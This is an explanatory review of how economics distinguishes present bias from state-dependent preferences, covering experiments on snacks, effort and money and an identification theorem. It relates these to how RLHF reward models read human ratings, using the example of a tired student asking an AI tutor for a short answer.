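# Present bias and state-dependent preferences in human feedback: whether ratings can tell them apart, and which an assistant should follow

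## Two reasons a person's choice can change, and how assistants learn from ratings

Present bias and state-dependent preferences are two explanations economists give for why a person plans one thing and later chooses another. Suppose a student decides at three in the afternoon to work through a full explanation of a statistics problem that night, with an AI assistant as tutor. At eleven she opens the assistant and asks for the short answer instead. She may be showing present bias, which means giving extra weight to what she feels now over everything that comes later. The effort of reading then counts for more at eleven than it did at three, so she changes her plan. Or she may have a state-dependent preference, which is one that changes with a condition such as hunger, fatigue or mood. In that case, she is tired enough that a long explanation would take more effort than it is worth to her,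 and the short answer is better for her that night.

The difference matters for AI because developers train assistants partly on people's ratings of answers, and a rating in favor of the short answer could come from either cause. It also matters for the student, who needs different help depending on the cause. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) works out the best way to help people who are deciding how much to save. It is best to remove every later choice if temptation is the only problem, and to leave every choice open if there is no temptation and people simply learn later what they need. With both at once, the best rule always includes a minimum level of savings, and it leaves less freedom the stronger the temptation is relative to the variation in people's needs. The rule can't simply make exceptions for need, because only the person knows her own need.

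An assistant is mostly in the outsider's position. It receives a request typed at eleven at night but has no measure of how tired the student is. Steering her back to the full explanation would help her if she is present-biased but waste her evening if she is exhausted.

### The present-bias formula

The standard model has two parameters. O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later*, a 1999 article on procrastination, took it over from earlier economists and motivated it with a thought experiment. Offer people seven hours of unpleasant work on April 1 or eight hours on April 15. In February nearly everyone would pick the seven hours, they suggest, yet on the morning of April 1 most would put the work off. In the model, a person at time t values a course of action as

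Uₜ = uₜ + β (δuₜ₊₁ + δ²uₜ₊₂ + δ³uₜ₊₃ + …)

Here uₜ is what she feels at time t, good or bad. The factor δ measures ordinary patience and shrinks the weight of each further period by the same proportion. The present-bias parameter β multiplies everything after the present. If β is 1, she has no present bias, and if it is below 1, she gives the present extra weight over every later moment.

Suppose the full explanation takes the student 6 units of effort to read and gives her 8 units of benefit later, in the exam. The short answer counts as zero. Let δ be 1, as O'Donoghue and Rabin do for simplicity, and let β be 0.7.

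- In the afternoon, cost and benefit both lie in the future, so the plan is worth 0.7 × (8 − 6) = 1.4. She plans to study.
- At eleven, the cost is now and only the benefit is later, so studying is worth −6 + 0.7 × 8 = −6 + 5.6 = −0.4. She asks for the short answer.

In the afternoon, β multiplies both terms, so it can shrink the plan's value but not change its sign. At night, β multiplies only the 8, so any β below 6/8, or 0.75, produces the reversal.

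Ordinary impatience cannot cause this. If the student discounted only by δ, she would weigh the exam against the evening's effort in the same proportion whenever she was asked. δ also cannot be low enough to make one night matter much. In a later review, *Present Bias*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015) point out that if people cared just 1% less about tomorrow than about today, compounded daily, they would give a year from now a weight of only 0.026. Nobody is that impatient over a year, so noticeable impatience over a day suggests a special weight on the present. They also stress that the model applies to when people feel things, not when payments are made, so the 6 and the 8 are units of well-being.

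Other discounting rules can generate the same pattern. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give an example in which buying a gym membership has a payoff of −1, working out has a payoff of −16, and the benefit that follows has a payoff of 30. The person divides each payoff by one plus the number of steps until it arrives. Before she buys the membership, the whole sequence is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so she buys it. Once she is at the gym, working out and getting the benefit is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she goes home.

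People with present bias differ in whether they foresee their own reversals. A student who knows about her bias might tell the assistant at three o'clock to withhold the short answer at eleven. One who is unaware of it would see no reason to give that instruction, and might make the same plan again the next day. O'Donoghue and Rabin think most people are partly aware of their bias.

### The same switch with no inconsistency

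Now remove the bias, setting β to 1, and let the student's state do the work. Economists write state-dependent utility as u(option, state): the value of an option depends on what it is and on the condition of the person who gets it. Say the full explanation still brings 8 later, but costs 6 to read when she is rested and 8.4 when she is tired. Then

u(full explanation, rested) = 8 − 6 = 2
u(full explanation, tired) = 8 − 8.4 = −0.4

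and the short answer is worth 0 in either state. In the afternoon she does not know how she will feel, but she knows from experience that she is tired one night in four. The plan is worth 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × (−0.4) = 1.4. At eleven, on a tired night, studying is worth −0.4.

The two numbers are the same as before, but this student made no mistake at either hour. At eleven, she would still say the plan was reasonable given what she knew at three, and she would have agreed at three that she should take the short answer if she was tired that night.

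Economists call her fatigue a taste shock, which is a change in what a person wants that arrives between planning and choosing and that the analyst does not see. Amador and colleagues combine the shock and the bias in one expression, which multiplies present feelings by θ and later ones by β. For the student, studying at eleven is worth −6θ + 8β, and she drops the plan whenever θ/β is above 8/6. She would drop it with a θ of 1.4 and no bias (β = 1), or with a β of 0.7 and no shock (θ = 1). This gives some intuition for why choice data often cannot separate the two causes, as Strack and Taubinsky (2026) proved in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*.

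O'Donoghue and Rabin call preferences time-consistent if a person's relative preference for an earlier over a later date is the same no matter when she is asked. That works when nothing else changes, but when states vary, a sensible person will sometimes change her mind in response to new information. Strack and Taubinsky allow for this by calling a person time-consistent if she ranks options in advance by the correctly expected value they will have when the time comes. The student who is tired one night in four, and knows it, meets this definition, but the student with a β of 0.7 does not, since she would drop the plan even on a night when nothing had changed except the hour.

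The word "correctly" rules out a further cause of broken plans. Projection bias is the habit of predicting future wants as if one's present state would last. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, model the prediction as a mixture:

predicted value = (1 − α) × u(option, future state) + α × u(option, present state)

An α of 0 means accurate prediction, and an α of 1 means that the person expects to feel later exactly as she feels now. Suppose the student is rested at three and knows for certain that she will be tired at eleven. With an α of 0.5, she predicts that studying will be worth 0.5 × (−0.4) + 0.5 × 2 = 0.8, so she plans to study. At eleven she finds that it is worth −0.4. To an observer, her change of mind again looks like present bias, and O'Donoghue and Rabin warn that researchers have sometimes confused the two. But here the plan was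 the mistake and her late-night request is the sound choice, so an assistant that held her to the plan would be enforcing the mistake.

Whether evidence can tell such causes apart is a question of identification. A given kind of data identifies a quantity such as β if an unlimited amount of that data would determine its value. If two values of β would produce exactly the same data, under assumptions the analyst cannot rule out, more of that data would reduce noise but could not show which value is correct. That requires a different kind of observation or a further assumption.

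### A state is not a framing

A person's answer can also change because the question is worded differently. Psychologists have long known that people choose differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% mortality rate, though the two are equivalent. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that such effects are widespread in the ratings developers use to train assistants. On contested or unfamiliar questions, they write, people often form a preference on the spot from whatever stands out. Some responses are non-attitudes, given by people who have no preference on the matter.

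Fatigue changes what the student gets out of the explanation, whereas calling the same text "thorough" on one screen and "long" on another changes only how she describes it. In principle, rewording the question while she is equally tired can distinguish the two effects. If she wants a short answer because she is tired, she should still want one after the rewording, but a preference created by the label should not persist. Ghafouri and colleagues list robustness to wording and stability over time among the marks of a genuine preference. But a genuine preference that depends on the rater's state can hold across different wordings and still change over time, so instability alone is weak evidence that the rater had no genuine preference to report.

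### From ratings to an assistant

Developers use people's judgments to shape an assistant mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard recipe, which OpenAI established in 2022 with InstructGPT. Developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions, then take three steps.

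Developers first collect preference labels. For each label, a rater, usually a paid worker, reads a prompt and two candidate answers and marks the better one. InstructGPT used about 33,000 prompts at this stage.

Next they train a reward model, commonly a copy of the language model with a small added layer that outputs a single number, the score, for a prompt and an answer together. To connect scores with labels, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical rule for paired comparisons. It sets the chance that a rater prefers answer a to answer b at

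P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rₐ − r_b))

where rₐ and r_b are the two scores. Equal scores give 50%. A score gap of 0.25 means that the higher-scoring answer wins 56% of labels. Training adjusts the reward model until the labels that raters actually gave are as probable as possible under this rule. Only gaps matter: adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, so a score means nothing except in comparison with another.

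In the last step they train the assistant itself. It generates answers to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Because the score is only a stand-in for what people want, developers add a penalty that keeps the assistant close to its starting point. (Lambert writes the strength of this penalty as β, and Skalse and Abate use the letter for the randomness of an agent's choices. Neither has anything to do with present bias.)

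This procedure hardly accounts for time. Reinforcement learning normally discounts later rewards, but Lambert explains that in RLHF an entire answer receives one score and developers usually turn discounting off. The student's effort tonight and her exam next week are not scored separately, so the label already includes whatever weight the rater gave to each. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on the theory of deep learning, notes more generally that the score reflects whatever aspects of an answer the annotator used to judge it. If 56% of raters prefer the short answer, its score ends up 0.25 higher, whether they were impatient or had good reason to want it short.

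Human ratings are now one source of training signal among several. Lambert describes a shift from human toward synthetic data, including AI feedback, in which a language model does the judging. For mathematics and code, developers increasingly use rewards that a program can check, such as whether the final answer is right. Training for DeepSeek's R1 model in 2025 centered on these rewards, though its last stage also used reward models for general preferences. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) reports that by 2026 some developers were training many specialist models and merging them into one. The leading companies do not publish full details, so outsiders cannot tell how much training still relies on human labels. The role of human labels is clearest where no program can check the result, as with style and preferences that are hard to quantify, such as how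 much to explain to a student at eleven at night. AI judges do not get tired, but those fitted to human judgments may reproduce whatever influenced the human raters.

It also matters whether a label comes from the user who asked for the answer or from a paid rater. Users give feedback by clicking a thumbs-up in the middle of a conversation or, on public sites such as Arena, by comparing two anonymous models' answers side by side. The student who clicks approval at eleven puts in the 6 units of effort herself and will get the 8 units in her own exam, so her present bias and her fatigue can both affect her click. A paid rater who reads her question the next morning has no exam to sit. He may still prefer the shorter text because he is tired, or because reading the longer one is work for him now, but then the label reflects his fatigue or workload, not hers.

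## Experiments on hunger, effort and delay

Economists and psychologists often use a revision design to test whether people keep to their plans. They ask for a choice in advance and ask again when the moment arrives. Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, varied people's hunger as well as the delay, so their experiment bears on both present bias and state-dependent preferences as explanations for a change of mind.

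Experimenters approached people at work in Amsterdam, in banks, insurance companies, a hospital, a university and several shops, and offered each a free snack in a week's time. The choice was between apples, bananas, crisps, nuts, Mars bars and Snickers. Some people chose just after lunch and others late in the afternoon, when most would be hungry. The experimenters also said whether they would bring the snack after lunch or late in the afternoon, so people could take their future hunger into account. This made four groups of 50. A week later the experimenters came back with all the snacks and asked what each person would like right away. They did not mention the earlier choice, and they told anyone who asked that they had no record of it.

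| When choosing | When the snack came | Chose fruit a week ahead | Chose fruit on the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 22% | 8% |
| Not hungry | Hungry | 44% | 12% |
| Hungry | Not hungry | 56% | 18% |
| Not hungry | Not hungry | 74% | 30% |

(The figures for the day follow from the number in each group who switched.)

Hunger affected the advance choices in two ways. People who expected to be hungry when the snack came chose less fruit, which makes sense if chocolate benefits a hungry person more. But as projection bias predicts, people who were hungry at the time of choosing also chose less fruit, by 18 to 22 percentage points, although that hunger would be gone long before the snack arrived. In a regression, Read and van Leeuwen put the effect of present hunger at 0.19 and that of future hunger at 0.32, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. If choices respond in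 proportion to predicted value, the present state gets a weight of 0.19/(0.19 + 0.32), so α in the projection-bias formula is about 0.37.

Delay had a larger effect. Across the four groups, about half the people chose fruit a week ahead, but only about 17% took it on the day. Of the 99 people who had chosen fruit, about 70 changed to something else, while about 5 of the other 101 changed to fruit.

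Projection bias cannot easily explain this drop. The people in the top and bottom rows were as hungry when they chose as they would be a week later, so projecting their present state onto the future would have given them roughly the right answer. Yet the share choosing fruit fell from 22% to 8% in one group and from 74% to 30% in the other. Read and van Leeuwen compare these people to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette. Such smokers know how strong the desire is, and they ask their future selves for self-control they won't exercise now.

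The experiment set hunger by time of day rather than by fasting, so people in the late afternoon may have been more tired as well as hungrier. The early choice also seems to have influenced the later one somewhat. If only hunger at the time of the snack mattered, the two groups who were not hungry then should have behaved alike, but 30% of one group took fruit and 18% of the other did. Many people felt they ought to stick to their first choice, and the experimenters had to remind them that they could have anything.

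After the research on office snacks, Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger studied the same question in *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice* using food deliveries in a food desert, a neighborhood where fresh food is hard to buy.

### Dividing unpleasant work between two dates

A choice between an apple and a Snickers shows which one a person prefers but not by how much, so it is a poor basis for calculating β. Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013), in *Working Over Time*, let people divide work between two dates instead, so that a change of mind could be large or small. (The published version appeared in 2015.)

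The experiment ran for seven weeks with 102 people at the University of California, Berkeley. They did dull tasks that each took a little under a minute, transcribing rows of blurry Greek letters or clearing lines in a version of Tetris. In week 1, they divided tasks between weeks 2 and 3. In week 2, they divided them again, but this time the week 2 tasks had to be done that same day. Each time, they chose at five exchange rates, with each task done in week 2 replacing between 0.5 and 1.5 tasks in week 3. A computer then picked one of their decisions at random, and they had to do the work it specified. Everyone who finished received $100 in week 7, regardless of how they had divided the tasks.

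The analysis covers 80 people. They assigned an average of 26.59 tasks to the earlier date when choosing in advance, and 24.12, or 9.3% fewer, when choosing on that date.

Getting from this drop to a value of β takes a model of effort. Augenblick and colleagues assume that work becomes more unpleasant the more of it a person does in one day. On the day itself, with e₁ tasks now and e₂ next week, the person minimizes

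(e₁ + 10)^γ + β (e₂ + 10)^γ

The 10 stands for the compulsory tasks that everyone did on each date. (Ordinary patience, δ, came out at almost exactly 1, so it can be left out here.) A γ above 1 means that each further task hurts more than the last, which gives people a reason to spread the work. When one task now replaces one task later, the best split satisfies

((e₁ + 10)/(e₂ + 10))^(γ−1) = β

When people choose in advance, β drops out, as it did in the student's afternoon plan, so the best split is 25 and 25. The estimate of γ, 1.589, comes from how strongly people responded to the exchange rates. Given γ, the difference between the two weeks' choices gives an estimate of 0.888 for β. With these values, a person who had planned an even split would do about 21.5 tasks today and leave 28.5 for next week.

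The same experimenters also asked people to divide $20 between dates three or six weeks apart, with interest for waiting. β was 0.974, or 0.988 when they used only the three-week delays, and the second figure is not reliably different from 1. One reason β for money is so close to 1 is that β applies to when people feel things, and people need not spend money on the day they receive it. People who were more present-biased about work also did not tend to be more present-biased about money (the correlation between the two βs was −0.05).

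Individual estimates showed that 56% of people were present-biased about work, but 29% took on more of it when the day came. The average effect also shrank when the experimenters repeated the whole procedure in weeks 4 to 6. The drop was 2.47 tasks in the first round and averaged 1.59 tasks over both rounds, so it must have been only about 0.7 in the second.

In *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) asked 100 people over seven weeks how many transcription tasks they would do at various wages, either immediately or at different future dates. At the same wages, people chose 10–12% fewer tasks for the present than for any future date, which gives a present-bias parameter (β) of 0.83. This pattern fits extra weight on the present better than ordinary impatience.

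Participants also predicted what they would choose when the time came, and they were too optimistic. Augenblick and Rabin estimate that participants understood no more than 24% of their own present bias, so someone with a β of 0.83 would expect it to be about 0.96 or higher. Cerrone and colleagues (2026) criticize this calculation for assuming that people are equally biased about effort and money, and equally aware of both biases, although experiments have repeatedly found less present bias for money.

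### How large is β?

These two estimates, 0.89 and 0.83, are at the low end for work experiments. *Temptation* (Reddinger, 2025) cites a 2021 meta-analysis by Imai, Rutter and Camerer of 28 studies in which people divided money or work between dates. The meta-analysis found an average β between 0.90 and 0.99 for work, depending on the correction for publication bias and similar distortions, and no present bias for money. In the earlier example, the student would drop her statistics problem only if her β were below 0.75, so a β of 0.95 would not make her drop it.

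Reddinger's own experiment suggests that the standard method may hide much of the effect. Experimenters usually ask for many decisions and carry out one at random, so each decision has a small chance of counting, which was 9% for a choice made on the day in the 2013 experiment. If people are tempted mainly by relief that is both immediate and certain, a 9% chance of relief may hardly tempt them.

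To test this, he asked people to divide 360 tasks between one Wednesday and the next. Each task was to count the zeros in a string of sixteen digits. People decided on the Monday before and again on the first Wednesday. In one group, each decision had a 10% chance of being carried out, as is usual, and the estimate of β was 0.895. In another group, people knew on the first Wednesday that the choice they were making would certainly be carried out, and the estimate was 0.281. At that value, people treat an hour of work next week like about 17 minutes of work now.

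This is one experiment, and its most striking result comes from a single decision per person. But if the result holds up, β is not a fixed trait that an experimenter can measure once and apply elsewhere. Two people with identical tastes could appear to differ in patience because their choices had different chances of taking effect.

### Delay or the date on the calendar

All of these designs compare a choice made in advance with one made later. By then the person's circumstances may have changed, for example because they have a cold or an exam the next morning. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, separated the effect of moving a reward closer from the effect of asking on a different date.

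He worked with first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia, in the tutorials they attended every week, which made it easy to pay them and gave them little reason to doubt that the money would come. Each student chose between $100 at one date and an amount between $99 and $110 a week later. The point at which she switched to the later payment shows how much she wanted for waiting. Students gave three such answers:

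- in week 0, about $100 today or more in a week
- in week 0, about $100 in week 4 or more in week 5
- in week 4, about $100 today or more in week 5

A student might want $104 to wait in the first case, $102 in the second and $104 in the third. She is patient only when the wait is far away, as present bias predicts, and her answers depend only on how far away the money is. Another student might answer $102, $102 and $106. She gave no special weight to the present in week 0, but she also breaks her plan because something about week 4 is different.

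In Halevy's terms, the second student's preferences in week 0 are stationary, because what she wants for waiting a week does not depend on how far off that week is. Her preferences are not time-invariant, because she answers the same question differently on different dates. Any two of stationarity, time-invariance and time-consistency imply the third. Most earlier work assumed time-invariance. Under that assumption, every broken plan must come from a failure of stationarity, which is where present bias shows up.

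The main group had 117 students. Of these, 48% were time-consistent if only exact matches between answers count, and 60% if answers may differ by $1. Of the students who were not time-consistent, 41% had stationary preferences by the strict count and 51% by the lenient one. Halevy paid a second group of 59 students under different rules. A similar share of them were time-consistent (42% or 56%), but only a little over a third of the rest had stationary preferences. His summary that about half of the inconsistent students had stationary preferences is therefore at the upper end of his figures. The first student's pattern was rare, and by the strict count only 3 of the 117 students and 5 of the 59 showed it.

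A shortage of cash probably explains part of the rest. In the main group, 25 students chose the immediate $100 every time on at least one list, even over $110 a week later. Those 25 included 18 of the 37 students who became less patient when week 4 arrived. A student who has run out of money before her rent is due may have good reason to give up $10 to avoid waiting a week. If she did not see the shortage coming, her earlier answer was reasonable too, and the change reflects a state-dependent preference rather than present bias.

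Halevy's students chose between sums of money, so his results do not carry over directly to effort or food. But he raises doubts about the work experiment by Augenblick and colleagues. Participants made their advance choices in the laboratory and their later ones online, and choices made on the day were much more likely to count. He notes that in a replication that removed the difference in how likely choices were to count, the drop in work was statistically significant only at high interest rates.

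### Does hunger make people more impatient?

A person's state can also change how much she minds waiting. Skrynka and Vincent (2019), in *Hunger increases delay discounting of food and non-food rewards*, tested 50 people in Dundee twice, about nine days apart. They had eaten within two hours before one session and fasted for ten hours before the other, in random order. Each time they made hypothetical choices about chocolate bars, money and music downloads, such as whether they would prefer a few bars now or ten later.

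The experimenters used the discounting rule from the gym example, with a rate k that can differ from person to person:

present value = reward / (1 + k × delay in days)

The half-life of a reward is the delay at which it loses half its present value. For food, the median half-life fell from 35 days when people had eaten to 3 days when they had fasted. At those values, ten chocolate bars promised in a week are worth about eight bars now to someone who has eaten and three to someone who has fasted.

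That drop alone does not prove that hunger makes people impatient. Suppose a hungry person values a chocolate bar twice as much as she would after eating, and she expects to have eaten by tomorrow. Even if she doesn't discount the future at all, she will choose six bars now over ten tomorrow, because 6 × 2 is more than 10. Her hunger would still produce a higher k in the formula.

The results for music and money are more informative, because neither directly relieves hunger. The half-life for music fell from 40 days to 12, and for money from 90 to 40. On average, the change for these goods was about a quarter (24.8%) of the change for food on a logarithmic scale. The change for money might reflect the fact that a hungry person can buy food with it, but the half-life for music changed about as much. Skrynka and Vincent compared six accounts of how hunger might affect choices, including one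 in which it affects only food and one in which it affects everything equally. The account in which hunger affects food strongly and everything else more weakly fitted best by a wide margin.

If that is right, present bias and state-dependent preference are less distinct than the two formulas suggest. Hunger can change both what an option is worth and how much weight a person gives to later outcomes of every kind. A hungry person who refuses to wait for a song is not obviously choosing what is best for her in that state.

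Other research on states has mixed results. Skrynka and Vincent mention a study in which hungry people discounted money less, though it compared different people with each other and, oddly, found that hungry people were more patient about food. They also cite a study by Libedinsky and colleagues that is more relevant to the tired student. It found that lack of sleep made people discount rewards more steeply when the rewards required effort, but did not change how they discounted delayed money. Tiredness may therefore make a long explanation less attractive without making the student less concerned about next week's exam.

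### Predicting how tired you will be

The snack experiment gives evidence of projection bias about hunger. Augenblick and Rabin tested for the same bias with fatigue. They asked people how many tasks they were willing to do, sometimes just before a stint of compulsory work and sometimes just after. People asked afterward were willing to do 4–12% fewer tasks. When the tasks are for a later date, the lower answers point to projection bias, because the tiredness will have passed by then. People might instead have learned during the compulsory work that the tasks were worse than they remembered, but the experiment ran for weeks, so they had plenty of chances to find that out.

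The effect extends beyond bodily states to curiosity. Read and van Leeuwen describe an experiment by Loewenstein, Prelec and Shatto in which people chose between a chocolate bar and the answers to a quiz. Those who chose before seeing the questions underestimated how curious they would become, and were much more likely to take the chocolate than those who had already tried the quiz.

*Projection Bias in Effort Choices* (Kaufmann, 2021) models a worker who has no present bias but breaks her plans because she underestimates how much harder work becomes as she tires. In the morning she plans a long day, and by evening she wants to stop. This does her no harm when she has one task with diminishing returns, since she still stops at the right point. It does more harm when a reward depends on finishing, because she starts projects that are too ambitious, works on them day after day and then abandons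 them. When she has several tasks, she does the urgent but unimportant ones first and leaves too little energy for the rest.

Researchers have studied projection bias much less than present bias. *Time's Influence*, a systematic review by Gülüm Taş, Maknoon and Rezaei (2025), includes 78 empirical studies of present bias but only 18 of projection bias.

### Rival explanations for the same shift

Augenblick and colleagues took more care than most to rule out other causes. They required ten tasks of each kind before every decision, so that people had just done the same amount of work in both weeks and projection bias should have affected both decisions equally. They checked whether people had run out of time on the day, and found that only 8 of the 80 chose with less than two hours left. To test whether the tasks had turned out harder than expected, they estimated the cost of effort separately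 for each week, and the present bias remained.

Uncertainty is harder to deal with. People may not know in week 1 how busy or tired they will be in week 2. In the experimenters' simulations, this usually raised the estimate of β, which would hide present bias rather than create it. But their main argument comes from week 4, when they let people choose whether their advance decisions or their later ones would be more likely to count. People who know they are present-biased should favor the advance decisions, while people who are only unsure how their week will go should prefer the flexibility of deciding later.

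When binding was free, 59% chose to bind themselves, and these were the people who had cut their work most in the first round. Their β was 0.835, against 0.965 for the others. This link between cutting work and choosing to be bound is better evidence for present bias than the drop in work alone, because tiredness or a busy week would not lead anyone to ask for less freedom. Still, hardly anyone would pay even 25 cents to be bound, and when the experimenters offered 25 cents to accept binding, 90% took it. Most people would therefore have changed their choice for 25 cents, and that choice is what separates the two groups.

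Two further experiments found changes of plan that present bias does not fully explain. *Why Do We Procrastinate?*, by Gibson and co-authors, compared present bias with over-optimism about future demands on one's time. These explanations predict different reactions when people receive information about their own past choices, because an over-optimistic person can learn from it that she will be busier than she expects. The results ruled out present bias as the only cause of inconsistency and fit over-optimism. *Choice reversal without temptation* (Casari and Dragone, 2015) followed people's plans over several dates and found many reversals, along with a demand for flexibility. Neither steady discounting nor hyperbolic discounting, which puts extra weight on the near future, could explain their choices.

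The experiments leave little doubt that delay and state both change people's choices on average, at least for food and effort. They give much less evidence about why any one person's choice changed. An office worker in Amsterdam who asked for an apple and took a Snickers a week later may have given in to temptation, or may have skipped lunch that day. The experimenters recorded only her two choices, and Strack and Taubinsky proved how little such records can reveal about β.

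## What choice data can prove about present bias

One plan and one change of mind cannot show whether fatigue or present bias caused the change. Strack and Taubinsky asked what an economist could learn from a perfect revision design with unlimited data.

In their setup, a person ranks some options in advance and ranks them again when the moment comes. Her advance ranking is fixed, but her later ranking depends on her state. The economist can't see her state, but he knows exactly how often each ranking occurs. He might know, for instance, that the student always wants the full explanation at three, and that at eleven she wants the short answer on 90 nights in 100. No real experiment comes close to providing such data, which would require observing the same person in the same situation endlessly, or endless identical people once each. In real studies, researchers ask each person once or twice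 and usually treat people who made the same advance choice as alike.

The economist then asks whether a time-consistent person, who ranks options in advance by their average value across states, could have produced these data. The data are evidence against time consistency only if no values for the options in each state would produce them.

With two options, state-dependent preferences can explain why a student plans to read the full explanation but wants the short answer on 90 nights out of 100. Suppose the full explanation is worth 1 less than the short answer on those 90 nights, but 20 more on the other ten, perhaps because she has a test the next day. Its average advantage is 0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 1 = 1.1, so she is right to plan on reading it and also right to drop the plan on most nights. The same reasoning holds for any frequency below 100%, provided the full explanation is worth enough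 more on the remaining nights. If she wants the short answer every night, the full explanation is worth less in every state and therefore on average, so a time-consistent student would not have planned to read it.

### The theorem and why it holds

The theorem extends this to longer lists of options that lie along a line, such as the number of tasks to do today. It assumes that the economist knows how the person ranked every pair in advance, and that her later preferences are single-peaked, meaning that she has a favorite number and likes other numbers less the further they are from it in either direction. Under these assumptions, the data rule out time consistency only if there is a pair that she always ranks the opposite way later. The published version calls this a sure direct preference reversal.

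Suppose someone plans to do half her work today. To prove that she is time-inconsistent, an economist would have to see her do less than half every time, or more than half every time. If she sometimes keeps to the plan, a time-consistent person could have made the same choices. Strack and Taubinsky know of no study of revised choices in which people depart from their plans in the same direction every time.

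The proof relies on rankings showing the order of a person's preferences but not their strength. It starts with the option she ranked last in advance. If there is no sure reversal, each other option beats it in at least one later state. Strack and Taubinsky show that its average value can then be made as low as one likes without changing any later ranking or the average value of any other option. Making it low enough puts the option last on average, which matches the advance ranking. The proof then sets that option aside and repeats the step with the one ranked second to last, and so on up the list. The resulting values fit both the plans and the later choices.

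Single-peakedness matters because lowering one option in some state also lowers everything ranked below it in that state. When preferences are single-peaked, the analyst can undo these side effects elsewhere. Without single-peakedness, this isn't always possible. In one example, a person ranks six options in advance from 1 (worst) to 6 (best), so she must prefer an equal chance of 2, 4 or 6 to an equal chance of 1, 3 or 5. In each of two later states, her ranking changes so that she must prefer the equal chance of 1, 3 or 5. No pair of options reverses in both states, but a time-consistent person could not have produced these rankings.

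Such hidden contradictions could in principle occur when people choose from a menu with no natural order, such as six snacks, but not if each option is sometimes the person's favorite. The statistical models that economists usually fit to menu choices assume that each option sometimes is, because their random term gives every option some chance of being the favorite. Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger used such a model for food deliveries.

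Even a definite reversal would not prove present bias. A person who overestimates how free she will be next week also fails to rank options by their true expected value, so she counts as inconsistent here. Someone for whom resisting temptation takes effort could produce the same data.

### A fall from 50% to 20% without temptation

The theorem shows that suitable values exist but does not describe them. Strack and Taubinsky give an example based on the Amsterdam snack experiment. They put the share choosing a healthy snack at about 50% a week ahead and 20% on the day.

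Suppose that when the snack arrives, 80% of people feel normal and value the unhealthy snack 1 unit more than the healthy one. The other 20% have eaten far too much and crave something light, so they value the unhealthy snack 5 units less. A person who orders in advance, without knowing which group she will be in, expects the unhealthy snack to be worth 0.2 units less on average (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−5) = −0.2), so she orders the healthy one.

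Suppose 38% of people are in her position and the other 62% already know how they will feel. Everyone in the 38% orders the healthy snack, and so does a fifth of the 62%, for a total of about 50% (0.38 + 0.62 × 0.2). On the day, only the 20% who have overeaten take it. About 30% of people switch from healthy to unhealthy and nobody switches the other way, even though nobody in the example has any present bias. (The 2022 working paper gives 38% for the switchers, but a fifth of that group would keep the healthy snack.)

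The example works only if the healthy snack matters more than four times as much to the people who end up wanting it as the unhealthy snack does to everyone else. The real data require a smaller ratio. Of the 99 office workers who ordered fruit, about 70 switched and 29 kept it. If they were all alike when they ordered, their choices were time-consistent only if fruit was worth at least 70/29, or about 2.4, times as much to those who kept it as the alternative was to those who switched. Read and van Leeuwen recorded what people took but not how much they cared, so their data can't show whether it was.

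### One set of work data and many values of β

Asking people to divide work between two dates gives richer data but does not remove the problem. In Strack and Taubinsky's second example, a person plans to do half of a job on one day and half later. When the first day comes, she does 45% of the job on average, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. These figures are close to those in the experiment by Augenblick and colleagues.

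The unpleasantness of doing a share x of the work on a given day is θx^γ. The taste shock θ can differ between the two days, and γ plays the same role as in the real experiment. The economist even knows its value. The formulas that Strack and Taubinsky derive in the appendix to the published version can all be written as

log β = (γ − 1)m + k(γ − 1)²v/2

Here m and v are the mean and variance of the logarithm of the ratio of work done today to work left for later. The economist calculates both directly from the data, and in the example they are about −0.2 and 0.25. The value of k depends instead on what the economist assumes the person learned between making the plan and starting work.

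| What she learns by the day itself | k | β if γ = 2 | β if γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How hard each day is, with the two unrelated | 0 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Only how hard today is | −1 | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| Only how hard the later day is | 1 | 0.93 | 1.11 |
| How hard today is, and half of this carries over | −3 | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| How hard today is, and this grows by half later | 5 | 1.53 | 8.17 |

("Half" refers to the shock on a logarithmic scale.)

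All ten values fit the same data perfectly. They describe people ranging from one who hardly cares about the future to one who cares about it eight times as much as the present. The usual way of estimating β from such experiments corresponds to the top row. That row's value is neither an upper nor a lower limit on β, since other assumptions give both higher and lower values.

Learning matters so much because the shocks are skewed. In the example, very bad days are rare, but they are bad enough that a typical day is easier than the mean. Someone who learns only how hard today is will usually find it easier than she had allowed for, and should do more than she planned. If she does less, her present bias must be stronger than it looks. Someone who learns only about the later day will usually find that day easier than she had allowed for, which gives her a good reason to put work off. Her present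 bias must then be weaker than it looks, with β closer to 1.

The most extreme values of β, 0.15 and 8.17, require extreme assumptions. θ has to vary so much that the same work is more than seven times as unpleasant on a day one standard deviation worse than typical, and γ has to be 3, when the estimate from the real experiment was 1.589. With γ at 1.589, the formula gives 0.89 for the top row, in line with the published estimate of 0.888, and a range of 0.78 to 1.10 across all five rows. The work then needs to be only 1.8 times as unpleasant on a bad day as on a typical one. So the example exaggerates how little can be learned from the data, but a β of 1 is still well within the range.

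### How much of a revision is a shock?

Strack and Taubinsky also reanalyzed the real data from this experiment. They started from the β that Augenblick and colleagues had estimated for each person by assuming that only present bias changes a plan. Strack and Taubinsky supposed instead that everyone has the same β and that the estimates differ because people had different shocks. If a shock multiplies the disutility of work on either day, the true β could be anything between the lowest and the highest estimate.

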